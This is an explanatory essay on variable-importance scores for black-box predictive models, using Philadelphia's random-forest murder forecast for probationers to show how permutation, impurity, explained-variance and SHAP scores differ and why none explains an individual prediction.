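# Variable importance without explanation: complex predictive models in high-stakes decisions

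## What is the problem with reporting importance for a model nobody can explain?

Courts, hospitals, banks and employers use predictive models to estimate things such as whether a parolee will reoffend, a patient will recover or a borrower will repay. A model turns recorded facts about a case, such as age or number of prior convictions, into a prediction. Each recorded fact is a predictor, also called a variable or a feature.

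Many accurate models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from the predictors to a prediction. Their developers often publish a ranking of the predictors by variable importance, a score for how much the model, or its accuracy, depends on each predictor across many cases. Scores that developers rank or rescale for comparison, often as shares of 100%, are called relative importance. Such a ranking gives information about the model, but it does not explain how the model reached its prediction about a particular person, and the people who act on predictions mostly deal with one person at a time.

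### A murder forecast in Philadelphia

In 2005 Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania for a way to forecast murder. The department supervised about 50,000 people. A typical officer handled 150 to 200 people and saw most of them once a month. In 2006 the department's clients made up over 22% of the city's murder arrestees and 16% of its murder victims. Officials wanted to find the few people at greatest risk of killing and move them to a special unit with small caseloads.

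In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) built a model to predict who would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years of their case beginning. They used over 66,000 cases that began between January 2002 and June 2004, training the model on 30,000 chosen at random and testing it on the rest. The predictors were information that intake staff already had, including age, gender, race, criminal record and features of the person's neighbourhood.

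Only 322 of the 30,000 training cases, about 1.1%, ended in such a charge. A model that flagged nobody would have been right about 99% of the time but useless, so the researchers asked officials how bad each kind of mistake was. The officials judged missing a murderer to be roughly ten times as bad as a false alarm, since a false alarm mainly meant spending money on services the person might have needed anyway. The researchers built that ratio into the training.

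They then published a chart that ranks 21 predictors by permutation importance, which is the accuracy a model loses when someone shuffles one predictor's values among the cases. Age ranked first. Shuffling it raised the share of actual homicide cases that the model got wrong from 57% to 69%, or about 39 more of the 322 homicide cases in the training data. Shuffling age at first contact with the adult courts added about 8 points, and shuffling the number of prior gun convictions added about 6. Gender, prior convictions for violence, total prior convictions and race came next, in that order.

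The results on the test cases, which had played no part in building the model, look like this:

| | Model flagged the person | Model did not flag the person |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide or attempted homicide charge followed | 147 | 198 |
| No such charge followed | 2,193 | 30,652 |

The model flagged 43% of the people who were later charged. About 6 in every 100 people it flagged were charged, compared with 1 in 100 of everyone under supervision. Berk and colleagues give a slightly higher figure, a little under 8 in 100, and call it an eightfold improvement, but the results in the test table are closer to sixfold. That is still a large improvement for a department deciding where to assign a handful of officers.

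An officer in the special unit might review the file of a flagged man who is 24, has one gun conviction and first appeared in adult court at 17. The officer can work out from the error counts that there are about fifteen false alarms for every correct flag, so this man will most likely not be charged with homicide in the next two years. The officer also knows from the chart that age, early court contact and gun convictions matter a good deal to the model's accuracy over thousands of cases.

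The officer cannot tell whether any of the three had much to do with *this* flag. The gun conviction may have tipped it, or the man's age may have done so in combination with something much lower on the chart, like the neighbourhood he lives in. If the gun conviction turned out to be a clerical error, the officer would not know whether the flag should be removed too. The officer might guess that the man was flagged because he is young and has a gun conviction. That guess may be right, but nobody can check it against the chart, which is exactly the same for a flagged 45-year-old with no gun record.

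Berk and colleagues mainly wanted a useful forecasting device, but they published the importance chart because the department's acceptance of the device depended in part on whether the results broadly made sense. The chart is reasonable as a plausibility check. If it had ranked "has a recorded ZIP code" first, someone should have rechecked the data.

Checking whether the most important variables make sense is a weak test of a model, and readers have relied on it too much. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*, a 2017 digest of the study for policymakers, acknowledges that it can be difficult to identify how much each factor contributes in machine learning. It then says that the top three factors make sense as predictors, "lending additional credibility to the tool". But the same forest, with the same top predictors, produced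 all 2,193 false alarms. Berk himself has claimed much less. In *Black Box Justice*, a magazine profile by Popp (2017), he says that the accuracy a model loses without a given variable is "just an association", that he doesn't know why it arises, and that he has "no explanatory power".

Starting in March 2009, the department replaced the murder model with three successive models, which Barnes and Hyatt (2012) document in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*. These models sort people into high, moderate and low risk, where high risk means a forecast of at least one serious offence within two years. Serious offences include robbery, aggravated assault and sexual crimes as well as murder. None of the three models used race. The first two used average household income in the person's ZIP code, but the third, which went live in November 2011, did not. The 2009 error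 counts are evidence only about the murder model. Barnes and Hyatt again pair a forest with a ranking of its most influential predictors, and prior stays in the county prison system rank first.

### How the model gets from a file to a forecast

The Philadelphia models are random forests, and a random forest consists of decision trees.

To grow a decision tree, a computer starts with all the training cases and finds the predictor and cut-off that best separate people who had the outcome from people who didn't. A common measure of this separation is the Gini index. For each of the two groups a split would create, the computer calculates *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people in the group who had the outcome. This is zero when everyone in the group has the same outcome and reaches its maximum, 0.25, when the group is evenly divided. The computer picks the split with the smallest total.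 In Berk and colleagues' example, the first split separates people under 23 from everyone else. The next splits might divide the younger group by gender and the older group by whether they have a felony conviction. The computer keeps splitting until it no longer helps. It then assigns each final group the outcome that most of its members had, and predicts that outcome for any new person who falls into the group.

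Decision trees are easy to read. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalls showing a large tree about delays in criminal trials to an assembly of Colorado judges. One split separated out a district where cases took longer, and on his way out he overheard one judge tell another that he had always known that district was dragging its feet. But single trees are only fair predictors, and they are unstable, since a small change in the data can produce a quite different tree.

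A random forest deals with both problems by growing hundreds of trees. The computer grows each tree from a fresh random sample of the training cases, drawn with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and about a third don't appear at all. At every split it considers only a few randomly chosen predictors, perhaps three. To classify a new case, the forest runs it through every tree and takes the majority vote, so the quirks of individual trees tend to cancel out. If 251 of 500 trees predict homicide, for example, the forecast is homicide.

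Most of the trees can forecast "homicide" for a group of people of whom 94 in 100 will face no such charge. The researchers treated a missed homicide case as ten times worse than a false alarm, and they built in that ratio by changing the mix of homicide and other cases in each tree's sample. This made the trees much more likely to forecast homicide. An officer who saw only the forecast could easily misread it to mean that a murder was more likely than not.

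Gradient boosting, the other common way of combining trees, builds them in sequence. The computer starts with a crude guess, such as the overall rate of the outcome, and measures the error for each training case. It grows a small tree to predict those errors and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the running prediction. It then repeats the process on the remaining errors, often for hundreds of rounds. The final prediction is the sum of the first guess and all these additions. Berk and colleagues thought boosting would probably have done about as well as their forest, but they didn't use it because the software available then couldn't treat one kind of error as worse than the other.

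Neither procedure is mysterious, and every step could be printed out. A reader can follow the first few splits in a tree, as Barnes and Hyatt show with part of one path through tree number 404 of their third model. The first split is on whether the person's first adult charge for violence came before the age of 25.95, and it sends 38.9% of the 119,988 cases one way. The smaller group is then split by the number of years since the last serious offence, and the larger one by age at the first adult offence of any kind.

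But the full model has 8.74 million decision points. Any one person's file meets only a small fraction of them, which still means thousands of comparisons per forecast. A printout of those comparisons would be complete and accurate, but it wouldn't help the officer understand the forecast. Age would appear many times with different cut-offs, each applying only to people who had already passed a particular series of earlier splits, and some trees would disagree with others about the forecast. Boosted models are arguably even harder to understand, because each tree makes sense only as a correction to the sum of all the trees before it.

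Cutting the number of predictors doesn't make the model easier to understand. The first two live models used 34 and 48 predictors and had 4.57 million and 1.20 million decision points. The third used only 12 predictors and was the largest. Breiman, the leading promoter of random forests, gave them an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, while he gave single trees a B for prediction and an A+ for interpretability.

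### Too complex, or kept secret

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for data analysts, uses "black box" both for models whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand and for proprietary models.

The murder model was opaque only because it was complex. Its developers published the predictors, the algorithm and the error tables, and they praised statistical forecasts as "transparent and debatable". They had a point, because a citizen of Philadelphia could look up whether the model used race (it did) and how leaving race out would affect its accuracy (about 2% more forecasting error), and could argue about whether that increase was acceptable. A probation officer's hunch can't be checked in this way. But the published information doesn't help anyone follow a single forecast through the model's trees.

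A Dutch programme called System Risk Indication, which searched government records for signs of welfare fraud, was opaque because officials kept it secret. The New York Times (2020), in *An Algorithm That Grants Freedom, or Takes It Away*, reported that the authorities did not tell people that they were on its list or how it reached its decisions. The ministry argued that disclosure would interfere with investigations. The formula may have been simple, but outsiders had no way to know. In February 2020, a district court ordered an immediate halt to the programme's use, partly because the government had not been open enough about how it worked.

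Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A court order or a statute can end secrecy. In 2019, for instance, Idaho passed a law requiring the methods and data behind bail algorithms to be public. Under such a law, a forest with 8.74 million decision points would be open to inspection but still too complex for anyone to follow.

An explanation of a prediction is an account of how the model got from a particular person's recorded facts to its output. It must be true to the model's calculation, and people must be able to follow and check it. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is designed so that its own calculation serves as the explanation. A black box needs a separate method to explain its predictions afterwards, and Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this approach is likely to perpetuate bad practice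 and may do catastrophic harm. A chart of importance scores provides neither kind of explanation, because it does not show how the model reached its prediction for any particular person.

The lack of an explanation matters more when a decision is high-stakes, meaning that a single error can do someone serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* points out that machine learning developed through low-stakes tasks, such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements. No one needs to know why a model showed somebody the wrong advertisement.

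The Philadelphia study's subtitle describes it as a high-stakes application, yet the officials who commissioned it thought false alarms did little harm. A person the model flagged got an officer with fewer than 20 cases and access to services such as cognitive behavioural therapy and job training, so 2,193 false alarms may be tolerable. Berk and colleagues acknowledged that many people would find the rate far too high to justify punishment or extra restraint. They also reported that Philadelphia judges had already asked for the forecasts to help them decide on bail. The forest and the chart would be the same for that use, but a false alarm could lead to jail. Berk later told The New York Times that he tailors each algorithm to a particular decision and that "the warranty doesn't apply" if someone moves it to another.

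### Prediction and understanding

Breiman made a serious argument in 2001 for drawing importance scores from models nobody can read. He separated two goals of data analysis: prediction, which means getting the outcome right for future cases, and information, which means learning how nature connects the predictors to the outcome. Most statisticians (98%, by his estimate) pursued both by assuming a formula for how the data came about, fitting it, and drawing conclusions from the weights. Breiman argued that such conclusions are about the formula and may be wrong if it represents nature poorly. He belonged to the other 2%, who treat nature's mechanism as unknown and judge a model by its accuracy on new cases. He answered the objection that nobody can read a random forest by saying that the goal was accurate information and that interpretability was only one way of getting it. Importance scores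 were a prime example of that information.

A ranking of variables by importance is useful to a scientist. One of Breiman's examples is a lymphoma data set with 81 cases and measurements on 4,682 genes. A researcher deciding which genes to study further needs a ranking across patients, and doesn't need to know how the forest classified any one of them. The officer with the flagged file needs to know why the model flagged that file, rather than which variables matter across all cases.

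## What does a variable importance score measure?

The Philadelphia chart shows permutation importance, but charts that look the same often show other scores. Developers mostly choose among four families of score: shares of explained variance, impurity reduction, permutation importance and mean absolute Shapley values. Each family measures something different, and they can rank the same predictors differently.

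### Shares of explained variance

The oldest family of importance scores comes from linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of predictors. A regression's fit is usually summarised by *R*², the share of the outcome's variance that it explains. Dividing *R*² among uncorrelated predictors is easy, because the amount each one adds does not depend on which others are already in the regression. Correlated predictors overlap in the variance they explain, so the amount each one adds does depend on the others.

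Suppose age alone explains 30% of the variance in some outcome, age at first arrest alone explains 25%, and the two together explain 35%. If age goes in first, it earns 30 points and age at first arrest earns the remaining 5. In the opposite order, age at first arrest earns 25 and age earns 10. The Lindeman-Merenda-Gold method averages over all possible orders, which here gives 20 points to age and 15 to age at first arrest. For predictor *j* out of *p* predictors, the formula is

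share(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *R*²(*S* with *j*) − *R*²(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of predictors that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the number of predictors in *S*. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*. The second is the increase in *R*² when *j* is added to *S*. The shares sum to the *R*² of the full regression.

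Dominance analysis uses the same regressions to compare predictors more strictly. One predictor completely dominates another if adding it raises *R*² more than adding the other does, whichever of the remaining predictors are already in the model. Often neither predictor dominates the other in this way, and analysts then average what each one adds, first across sets of the same size and then across sizes, which gives the Lindeman-Merenda-Gold share.

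Both methods need a regression for every possible set of predictors. The 12 predictors in Philadelphia's third live model would take 4,095 regressions, and the 48 in its second would take about 281 trillion. Relative weights are a shortcut. The computer replaces the predictors with the uncorrelated variables that resemble them most closely, and regresses the outcome on those. It then passes the credit back:

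weight(*j*) = Σ (correlation of *j* with stand-in *k*)² × (standardised weight of stand-in *k*)²

The sum runs over the stand-ins. In the example with two ages, this gives the same 20 and 15 points. With more predictors, the two methods usually give similar results.

All these scores divide the variance that a regression explains among its predictors. When predictors are correlated, the data don't determine how to divide the variance they explain jointly. Averaging over the orders in which predictors can enter the regression is a convention, and a reasonable one if there is no reason to prefer one order over another.

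### Impurity reduction in trees

A tree produces its importance scores as it grows. The computer credits each split's improvement in the Gini index to the predictor it split on:

improvement = *I*(parent) − (share sent left) × *I*(left) − (share sent right) × *I*(right)

Here *I* is a group's impurity, measured by the Gini index *p*(1 − *p*). The computer multiplies each improvement by the fraction of training cases that reach the split, adds up the results for each predictor, and averages these totals over the trees.

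Suppose 100 of 1,000 training cases reach a split on age, and half of those 100 had the outcome, so their impurity is 0.25. The split divides them into two groups of 50, with outcome rates of 80% and 20%. Each group has an impurity of 0.16, so the split reduces impurity by 0.09. Because a tenth of the training cases reached the split, it adds a tenth of that reduction, 0.009, to age's importance score.

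The score measures how much a predictor helped the computer sort the cases it was learning from, and it uses no new cases. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, that this score is more common than permutation importance for tree models because it comes directly from building the model.

### Permutation importance

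Permutation importance, the score in the Philadelphia chart, is the rise in a finished model's error after shuffling:

importance(*j*) = (1/*n*) Σ [ *L*(*y*, prediction with *j* shuffled) − *L*(*y*, original prediction) ]

The sum runs over the *n* cases, *y* is the true outcome, and *L* is the loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. When the outcome is a number, such as a house price, *L* is usually the squared error. For a yes-or-no forecast, it may be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. In a random forest, the computer usually calculates the score separately for each tree, using the cases not used to train that tree (about a third of them), and then averages the scores across trees.

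The score measures how much accuracy this particular model would lose if it received somebody else's value for the predictor. It also depends on which errors the analyst counts. Berk and colleagues counted only errors among the homicide cases. If they had counted errors among everyone, the other 99% of people would have dominated the scores.

### Mean absolute SHAP values

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. SHAP applies the rule to a single prediction, with the predictors as players. The formula is the one for the Lindeman-Merenda-Gold share, with *R*²(*S*) replaced by the prediction the model would make on average if it knew only the predictors in *S*. It credits each predictor with an amount φ, positive or negative, and the amounts sum to the gap between this prediction and the average one. To get a score for the whole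 model, analysts drop the signs and average over cases:

importance(*j*) = (1/*n*) Σ |φ(*j*)|

This score measures how far a predictor typically moves the model's predictions. The formula doesn't use the true outcomes, so a predictor can score highly by moving predictions in the wrong direction.

### The same predictor twice

A very small example shows how far these scores depend on the model's arrangement of its information. Let the outcome *y* equal a predictor *x* with variance 1, and let the model predict *y* by reading off *x*. It makes no errors. Shuffling gives each case the value *x*′ of some other case, and the average of (*x* − *x*′)² is the variance of *x* plus the variance of *x*′, which is 2. So *x* has a permutation importance of 2. (A model that ignored *x* and always predicted the average would have an error of only 1. Somebody else's value is worse than no value.)

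Now suppose the file contains *x* twice, perhaps because two agencies recorded it, and the model averages the two copies. Its predictions are still perfect. If the analyst shuffles one copy, the prediction moves by half as much as before, so the squared error is a quarter as large, 0.5. Shuffling both copies together, keeping them matched, brings the error back to 2, while shuffling them separately gives 1.5. The model has the same information as before, but each copy looks a quarter as important as the single *x* did. With ten copies, each would score 0.02.

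In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) show that in a linear model, a predictor's expected permutation importance is twice its variance times its squared weight. Halving the weight therefore quarters the score.

The other measures divide the credit differently. The SHAP figures below assume that *x* follows a bell curve. The impurity figures for two copies come from *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, in which Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) trained trees and forests on two perfectly correlated predictors. The last two rows show alternatives to ordinary shuffling that are described below.

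| Measure | *x* recorded once | Each copy when *x* is recorded twice |
|---|---|---|
| Lindeman-Merenda-Gold share | 100% | 50% |
| Impurity reduction, as a share | 100% | 100% and 0% in a single tree, 49% and 51% in a forest |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Shuffling only among cases that match on the other predictors | 2 | 0 |
| Increase in error after refitting without it | 1 | 0 |

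Duplicating a predictor can also change the ranking. If *y* is the sum of *x* and an unrelated predictor *z* with the same variance, *x* and *z* each score 2. If the data include *x* twice and the model averages the copies, *z* appears four times as important as either copy.

Exact duplicates are rare, but near-duplicates are common in administrative records. The Philadelphia chart includes both age and age at first contact with the adult courts, and both total prior convictions and prior convictions for violence. A reader can't find out how much that model depends on criminal history by adding up the bars.

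### Predictors with many possible values

Impurity scores can favour some types of predictor over others even when none is related to the outcome. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed this in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They generated 120 cases with a coin-flip outcome and five predictors unrelated to it. One predictor was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. They then grew a random forest, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. A sound measure would have treated all five predictors alike, but the average impurity score strongly favoured the continuous predictor and those with many categories.

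Impurity scores are inflated for predictors that can be split in many ways, because the algorithm searches for the best split. A predictor with two categories can divide the cases in only one way. A continuous predictor measured on 120 people has 119 possible cut-offs, and a predictor with 20 categories can form two groups in 524,287 ways. With that many attempts, some split will separate the training cases well by luck, and the resulting drop in impurity is added to the predictor's importance score.

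Permutation importance did better in the same experiment. The scores for all five predictors averaged about zero, as they should, but the scores for the predictor with 20 categories varied much more from run to run. An analyst normally has only one run, so a meaningless predictor with many categories can still score well above or below zero.

Strobl and colleagues proposed using a statistical test to choose the predictor for each split before searching for a cut-off, and drawing each tree's cases without replacement. With both changes, permutation scores and simple counts of splits became reliable. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, instead corrected the impurity score, with almost no extra computation. Analysts therefore have little reason to publish the uncorrected version, but it remains in wide use. Padmanabhan and colleagues list direction, thresholds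 and interactions as limitations of importance scores in tree models, but do not include this bias.

The bias matters for court and hospital records, which mix yes-or-no entries with ages, dates and postcodes. If age ranks above gender in a chart of impurity-based importance, part of the gap may arise because a tree can split age at more points than gender.

### Shuffling creates impossible people

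Shuffling a column is meant to break its link with the outcome, but it also breaks its links with every other predictor. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy means the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In Philadelphia, shuffling age at first court contact would have created 20-year-olds who first came to court at 45. The training data included no such people, but the model's predictions for them would count towards the score.

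Hooker and Mentch measured the effect with simulated data, where the right answer was known. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten predictors plus a little noise. The first five predictors had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In a linear model, the permutation scores still ranked the predictors by their weights. In random forests and neural networks, the scores ranked the two correlated predictors above the other three with the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2.

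Overlap between predictors can therefore raise or lower a score, and a finished chart doesn't show which effect was larger. In the example with two copies, it lowered the scores because the model had divided its weight between the copies. Here it raised them because flexible models give erratic predictions where they have no data. A forest's prediction for an impossible case is based on real cases that resemble it in one respect or the other, so the prediction can change a lot even if the shuffled predictor is irrelevant.

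Random forests favour correlated predictors while the trees are being built, before any values are shuffled to measure importance. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated twelve predictors, four of which were strongly correlated with one another. One of those four had no influence on the outcome. When several candidates were available for the first split, the trees used this predictor more often than uncorrelated ones with a large influence, because it was a good proxy for the three influential predictors it was correlated with. Later splits removed most, but not all, of this advantage.

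The size of the distortion depends heavily on the type of model. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) tested several models on a standard data set of Boston house values, with 506 entries and 13 predictors. One model, a linear regression that also included products of pairs of predictors, predicted well, with an *R*² of about 0.92 on data held back for testing. Ordinary shuffling ranked a zoning variable first, with a score of about 220, more than twice the variance of the house values (84). Restricting the shuffling to plausible cases reduced that score to 0.72, and measures of property tax and highway access then ranked highest.

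SHAP has the same weakness, because it also feeds the model made-up combinations of values. For one house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), the regression predicted 6.0, but SHAP assigned property tax a value of 448. The calculation used predictions for imaginary houses, including a prediction of about −1,000. The global score averages absolute SHAP values over all the houses, so it includes such numbers.

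The random forest that Borgonovo and colleagues trained on the same data was much less affected. A forest's predictions are averages of outcomes in its training data, so they stay within the range of those outcomes. This is somewhat reassuring about the Philadelphia chart, though Hooker and Mentch found that importance rankings from forests can still be wrong.

### Two remedies and what they cost

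The first remedy is conditional permutation, shuffling a predictor only among cases that are alike on the other predictors. In an example from Strobl and colleagues, hospitals with more complications after surgery have higher death rates, mainly because sicker patients raise both figures. The link disappears among equally ill patients, so conditional shuffling would give the complication rate a score near zero, whereas ordinary shuffling would give it a high score.

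Restricting the shuffling requires working out which values are plausible given everything else in the file. Strobl and colleagues use the forest's own splits to form groups of similar cases. Borgonovo and colleagues rescale every variable to a bell curve, predict each predictor from the others, and shuffle only the part they couldn't predict. They prove that this produces realistic cases if the rescaled variables jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution (a Gaussian copula). That assumption may suit house prices better than a criminal record full of yes-or-no entries. Their second method, which generates artificial stand-ins for each predictor, is valid under the same assumption, but it gave the zoning variable a score of 54, compared with 0.72 from the first. Restricting the shuffling clearly matters, but here two reasonable ways of doing it gave scores that differed by a factor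 of 75.

Refitting is the other remedy. The analyst removes the predictor, trains a new model without it and measures how much accuracy drops:

importance(*j*) = (error of the best model without *j*) − (error of the best model with *j*)

Alternatively, the analyst can shuffle the predictor before training the new model, which keeps the number of columns the same. No model then has to make predictions for kinds of cases missing from its training data, such as pregnant men. When Hooker and Mentch applied this second version to data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature, which had looked important, looked quite unimportant, probably because other columns carried much the same information.

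Refitting takes one extra model per predictor, so the 21 predictors in the Philadelphia chart would have required 21 more forests. Modern computers can usually handle that. The more serious problem is that refitting measures whether developers could have built an equally good model without the predictor, while the officer with the flagged file is dealing with the existing model.

Both remedies also give low scores to predictors that overlap. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional scores for the ten-predictor simulation. The first predictor's score falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when it becomes correlated with the second, even though its weight is 1 in both cases. If two predictors are exact copies, both score zero, and an analyst who deleted both for that reason would lose all the information they carry. Hooker and Mentch think the most reliable check is to remove or shuffle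 pairs of predictors together and then retrain the model. But 21 predictors form 210 pairs, and overlap may involve more than two predictors.

### What rescaling to 100% hides

Two models can have identical charts of relative importance even if one predicts much better than the other. Suppose one regression explains 80% of the variance in an outcome, and its three predictors contribute 40, 20 and 20 percentage points. Another explains 4%, with contributions of 2, 1 and 1. When the contributions are rescaled to sum to 100%, both charts show 50%, 25% and 25%.

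Importance shares sum to 1 even when there is nothing to explain. Ayad and colleagues created data sets of 1,000 cases with two predictors, and in some of them they flipped the yes-or-no outcome at random half the time, which removed any relationship between the predictors and the outcome. Single trees trained on these data were right between 48% and 58% of the time, about as often as guessing would be, but their importance shares still summed to 1. In the data set where the tree reached 58%, one predictor received a share of 1.0 and the other 0.0, which looks like a very clear finding even though neither predictor was related to the outcome.

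For most measures, the rescaled number isn't a share of a meaningful total. Shuffling each copy of *x* separately gave scores of 0.5 each, but shuffling them together gave 2, so "50%" is half of a sum that has no interpretation. Lindeman-Merenda-Gold shares are an exception because they add up to *R*² before rescaling, so printing *R*² next to the chart would solve the problem for them.

Padmanabhan and colleagues ranked predictors of heart disease with a random forest and with logistic regression, and both put the same cardiac test results near the top. They caution that such agreement does not show that a model predicts well, which requires testing it on patients whose data were not used to build it. The Philadelphia chart is fairly informative on this point because Berk and colleagues plotted the actual rise in error and also published the error counts.

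### Important as opposed to what?

According to recent work, an analyst can't say which measure gives a predictor's true importance without first specifying what it would mean for the predictor to be *un*important. Statisticians do this routinely when they test a null hypothesis, the claim that some effect is absent. Strobl and colleagues already treated shuffling as a test of this kind in 2008. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) turns the idea into a general framework with five main definitions of "irrelevant". The last column shows how each applies to the model that averages two copies of *x*.

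| Type of null | A predictor is irrelevant if | Is each copy of *x* irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | changing it, with the others fixed, never changes the model's prediction | No |
| Marginal | on its own, it is statistically independent of the outcome | No |
| Conditional | it is independent of the outcome once the other predictors are known | Yes |
| Risk-based | the best model without it has the same expected loss as the best model with it | Yes |
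| Causal | intervening to change it would leave the distribution of outcomes the same | The data cannot settle it |

A variable can be relevant in one sense and irrelevant in another. If an outcome occurs exactly when two coin flips differ, each coin is marginally irrelevant, since knowing one of them leaves the odds at even. But each is conditionally relevant, because it determines the outcome once the other is known. And if a treatment works only by lowering blood pressure, and the file also records blood pressure, the treatment is conditionally irrelevant even though it causes the recovery.

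Raskutti and colleagues ask which null hypothesis each method tests. Refitting the model without a predictor matches the risk-based null exactly. Impurity reduction matches none, and their table lists its target as "unclear". Shapley values based on predictive accuracy are intended to test the risk-based null but don't. A predictor that influences the outcome only through another predictor in the dataset adds nothing to the full model, but it still gets credit from all the subsets of predictors that leave the other one out.

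Permutation importance is harder to classify. Raskutti and colleagues mention it alongside refitting as a measure of predictive value, but in their simulations they group it with methods that test the functional null. The second classification fits better. Borgonovo and colleagues note that a closely related score based on unrestricted shuffling is zero only if the model does not depend on the predictor. This is the best argument for ordinary shuffling, because an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race should not choose a method that gives a score of zero whenever another column carries the same information.

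Officials can easily mistake one null for another when they remove a predictor. Philadelphia left race out of its later models, which made race functionally irrelevant by construction. The marginal null, that the forecasts are statistically independent of race, may still be false, depending on how closely the remaining predictors track race. Raskutti and colleagues show that several competing definitions of fairness differ in which kind of irrelevance they require of a protected characteristic.

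The choice of method also affects scientific results. Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve importance methods to the problem of distinguishing two types of breast tumour using 300 molecular measurements. Some methods spread importance over many measurements, while others concentrated it on a few. One protein, beta-catenin, scored highly on a method that tracks how the model's output responds to its inputs, but a test of whether a measurement adds information beyond the other 299 did not detect it. Both results can be right because the two methods measure different things, so a biologist would need to know what a score measures before ordering an experiment.

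Stating the null is an improvement, but it only defines what a score of zero means. Most published charts rank predictors that all score above zero. To interpret a 12-point loss of accuracy for age and a 6-point loss for gun convictions, for example, a reader still has to examine the formula behind the chart and the overlaps in the data.

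## Why does importance not explain how a prediction was reached?

An importance chart leaves out most of what a reader would need to work out how the model makes its predictions, even if the reader knows exactly which formula produced the chart and how much the predictors overlap. The Philadelphia murder model shows what is missing.

| Missing from the chart | A question the officer can't answer from it |
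|---|---|
| Direction | Does a larger local population raise or lower the forecast? |
| Shape | Does risk fall steadily with age, or drop and then level off? |
| Thresholds | How many gun convictions does it take to change the forecast? |
| Interactions | Does a gun conviction count for more at 20 than at 45? |
| The individual case | Did the gun conviction have anything to do with this man's flag? |
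| Cause | Would keeping a teenager out of adult court make him less likely to kill? |

A plus or minus sign beside each bar is often enough to show direction. Interactions are much harder to show, and a model with only two predictors illustrates why.

### Two opposite models with the same scores

Suppose two independent risk factors are each present in half of people. Model A predicts high risk when exactly one factor is present, and model B predicts high risk when both or neither are present.

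| First factor | Second factor | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Low | High |
| Present | Absent | High | Low |
| Absent | Present | High | Low |
| Absent | Absent | Low | High |

Suppose each model is used in a different city and is always right there. If an analyst shuffles the first factor, about half the people in each city receive a value different from their own. Their predictions flip from right to wrong, so the error rises from 0 to 50%. Shuffling the second factor has the same effect. Both importance tables therefore show a loss of 50 percentage points for each factor, even though anyone who moved from one city to the other would get the opposite prediction.

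Other measures of importance don't distinguish the two models either. Refitting without one factor also lowers accuracy by 50 points in both cities, because the other factor alone predicts no better than a coin flip. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.25 for each factor in both models. Adding plus or minus signs wouldn't help, because neither factor has an overall direction. In model A, the first factor raises the predicted risk of people who lack the second and lowers it for people who have it. In model B, it does the reverse.

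The example is contrived. Most real predictors have some effect on their own, and a chart misleads people less when the model's effects are simple. But the example proves that readers can't tell from importance scores how a model uses its predictors. The Philadelphia chart doesn't show the direction of any effect, so someone who concludes from it that the model flags young men with gun convictions is probably relying on what they already believed about crime.

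### Do response curves fill the gap?

A natural reply is that developers should publish curves alongside the chart, which is what Berk and colleagues did. They used partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one predictor changes. To draw the plot for age, the computer does the following:

1. It sets everyone's age to 18 and leaves the rest of each file unchanged.
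2. It runs the altered files through the forest and records the share that the forest forecasts as homicide.
3. It repeats this for 19, 20 and every other age in the data.
4. It plots the results against age.

For a predictor *j* and a value *v*, the height of the curve is

PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*v*, the other recorded facts of case *i*)

where *f* is the model's prediction and the sum runs over the *n* cases. Berk and colleagues put the result on a logarithmic scale. With two possible outcomes, their formula works out as half the log-odds, ½ log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the share of cases that the forest forecasts as homicide.

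The curve for age falls steeply from 18 to about 30, then stays flat. Berk and colleagues put the probability of a homicide charge at about twice as high for people in their late teens and early twenties as for people over 30. However, the curve tracks the forest's forecasts, and the researchers had tuned the forest to forecast homicide readily. They had expected risk to fall with age, but not to stop falling so early.

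Risk falls as age at first contact with the adult courts increases from 12 to about 30, then climbs slowly until 50. The researchers suggest that the climb may come from domestic violence, which often begins later in life than other crime, but they proposed this only after seeing the pattern. For prior violent convictions, risk rises most sharply between zero and two, and is roughly twice as high at ten as at zero.

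The curves show an officer that, on average, the model barely distinguishes between a 32-year-old and a 45-year-old on age, whereas the chart alone might lead the officer to assume that the 45-year-old is much safer. The curves also help to explain why the forest beat logistic regression, a standard method that gives each predictor a single weight. With the same predictors, the regression flagged only two of the 30,000 training cases, one of them wrongly. The comparison probably favors the forest, which had the ten-to-one cost ratio built in, but a method limited to straight lines would struggle with a risk that falls steeply until age 30 and then levels off.

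The number of African-American residents in a person's ZIP code ranks ninth on the importance chart, but the researchers could not explain the curve that shows how the forecast changes with it. The curve is flat up to about 20,000 residents, rises between 20,000 and 50,000, and is flat after that. The rise multiplies the probability by about 1.25.

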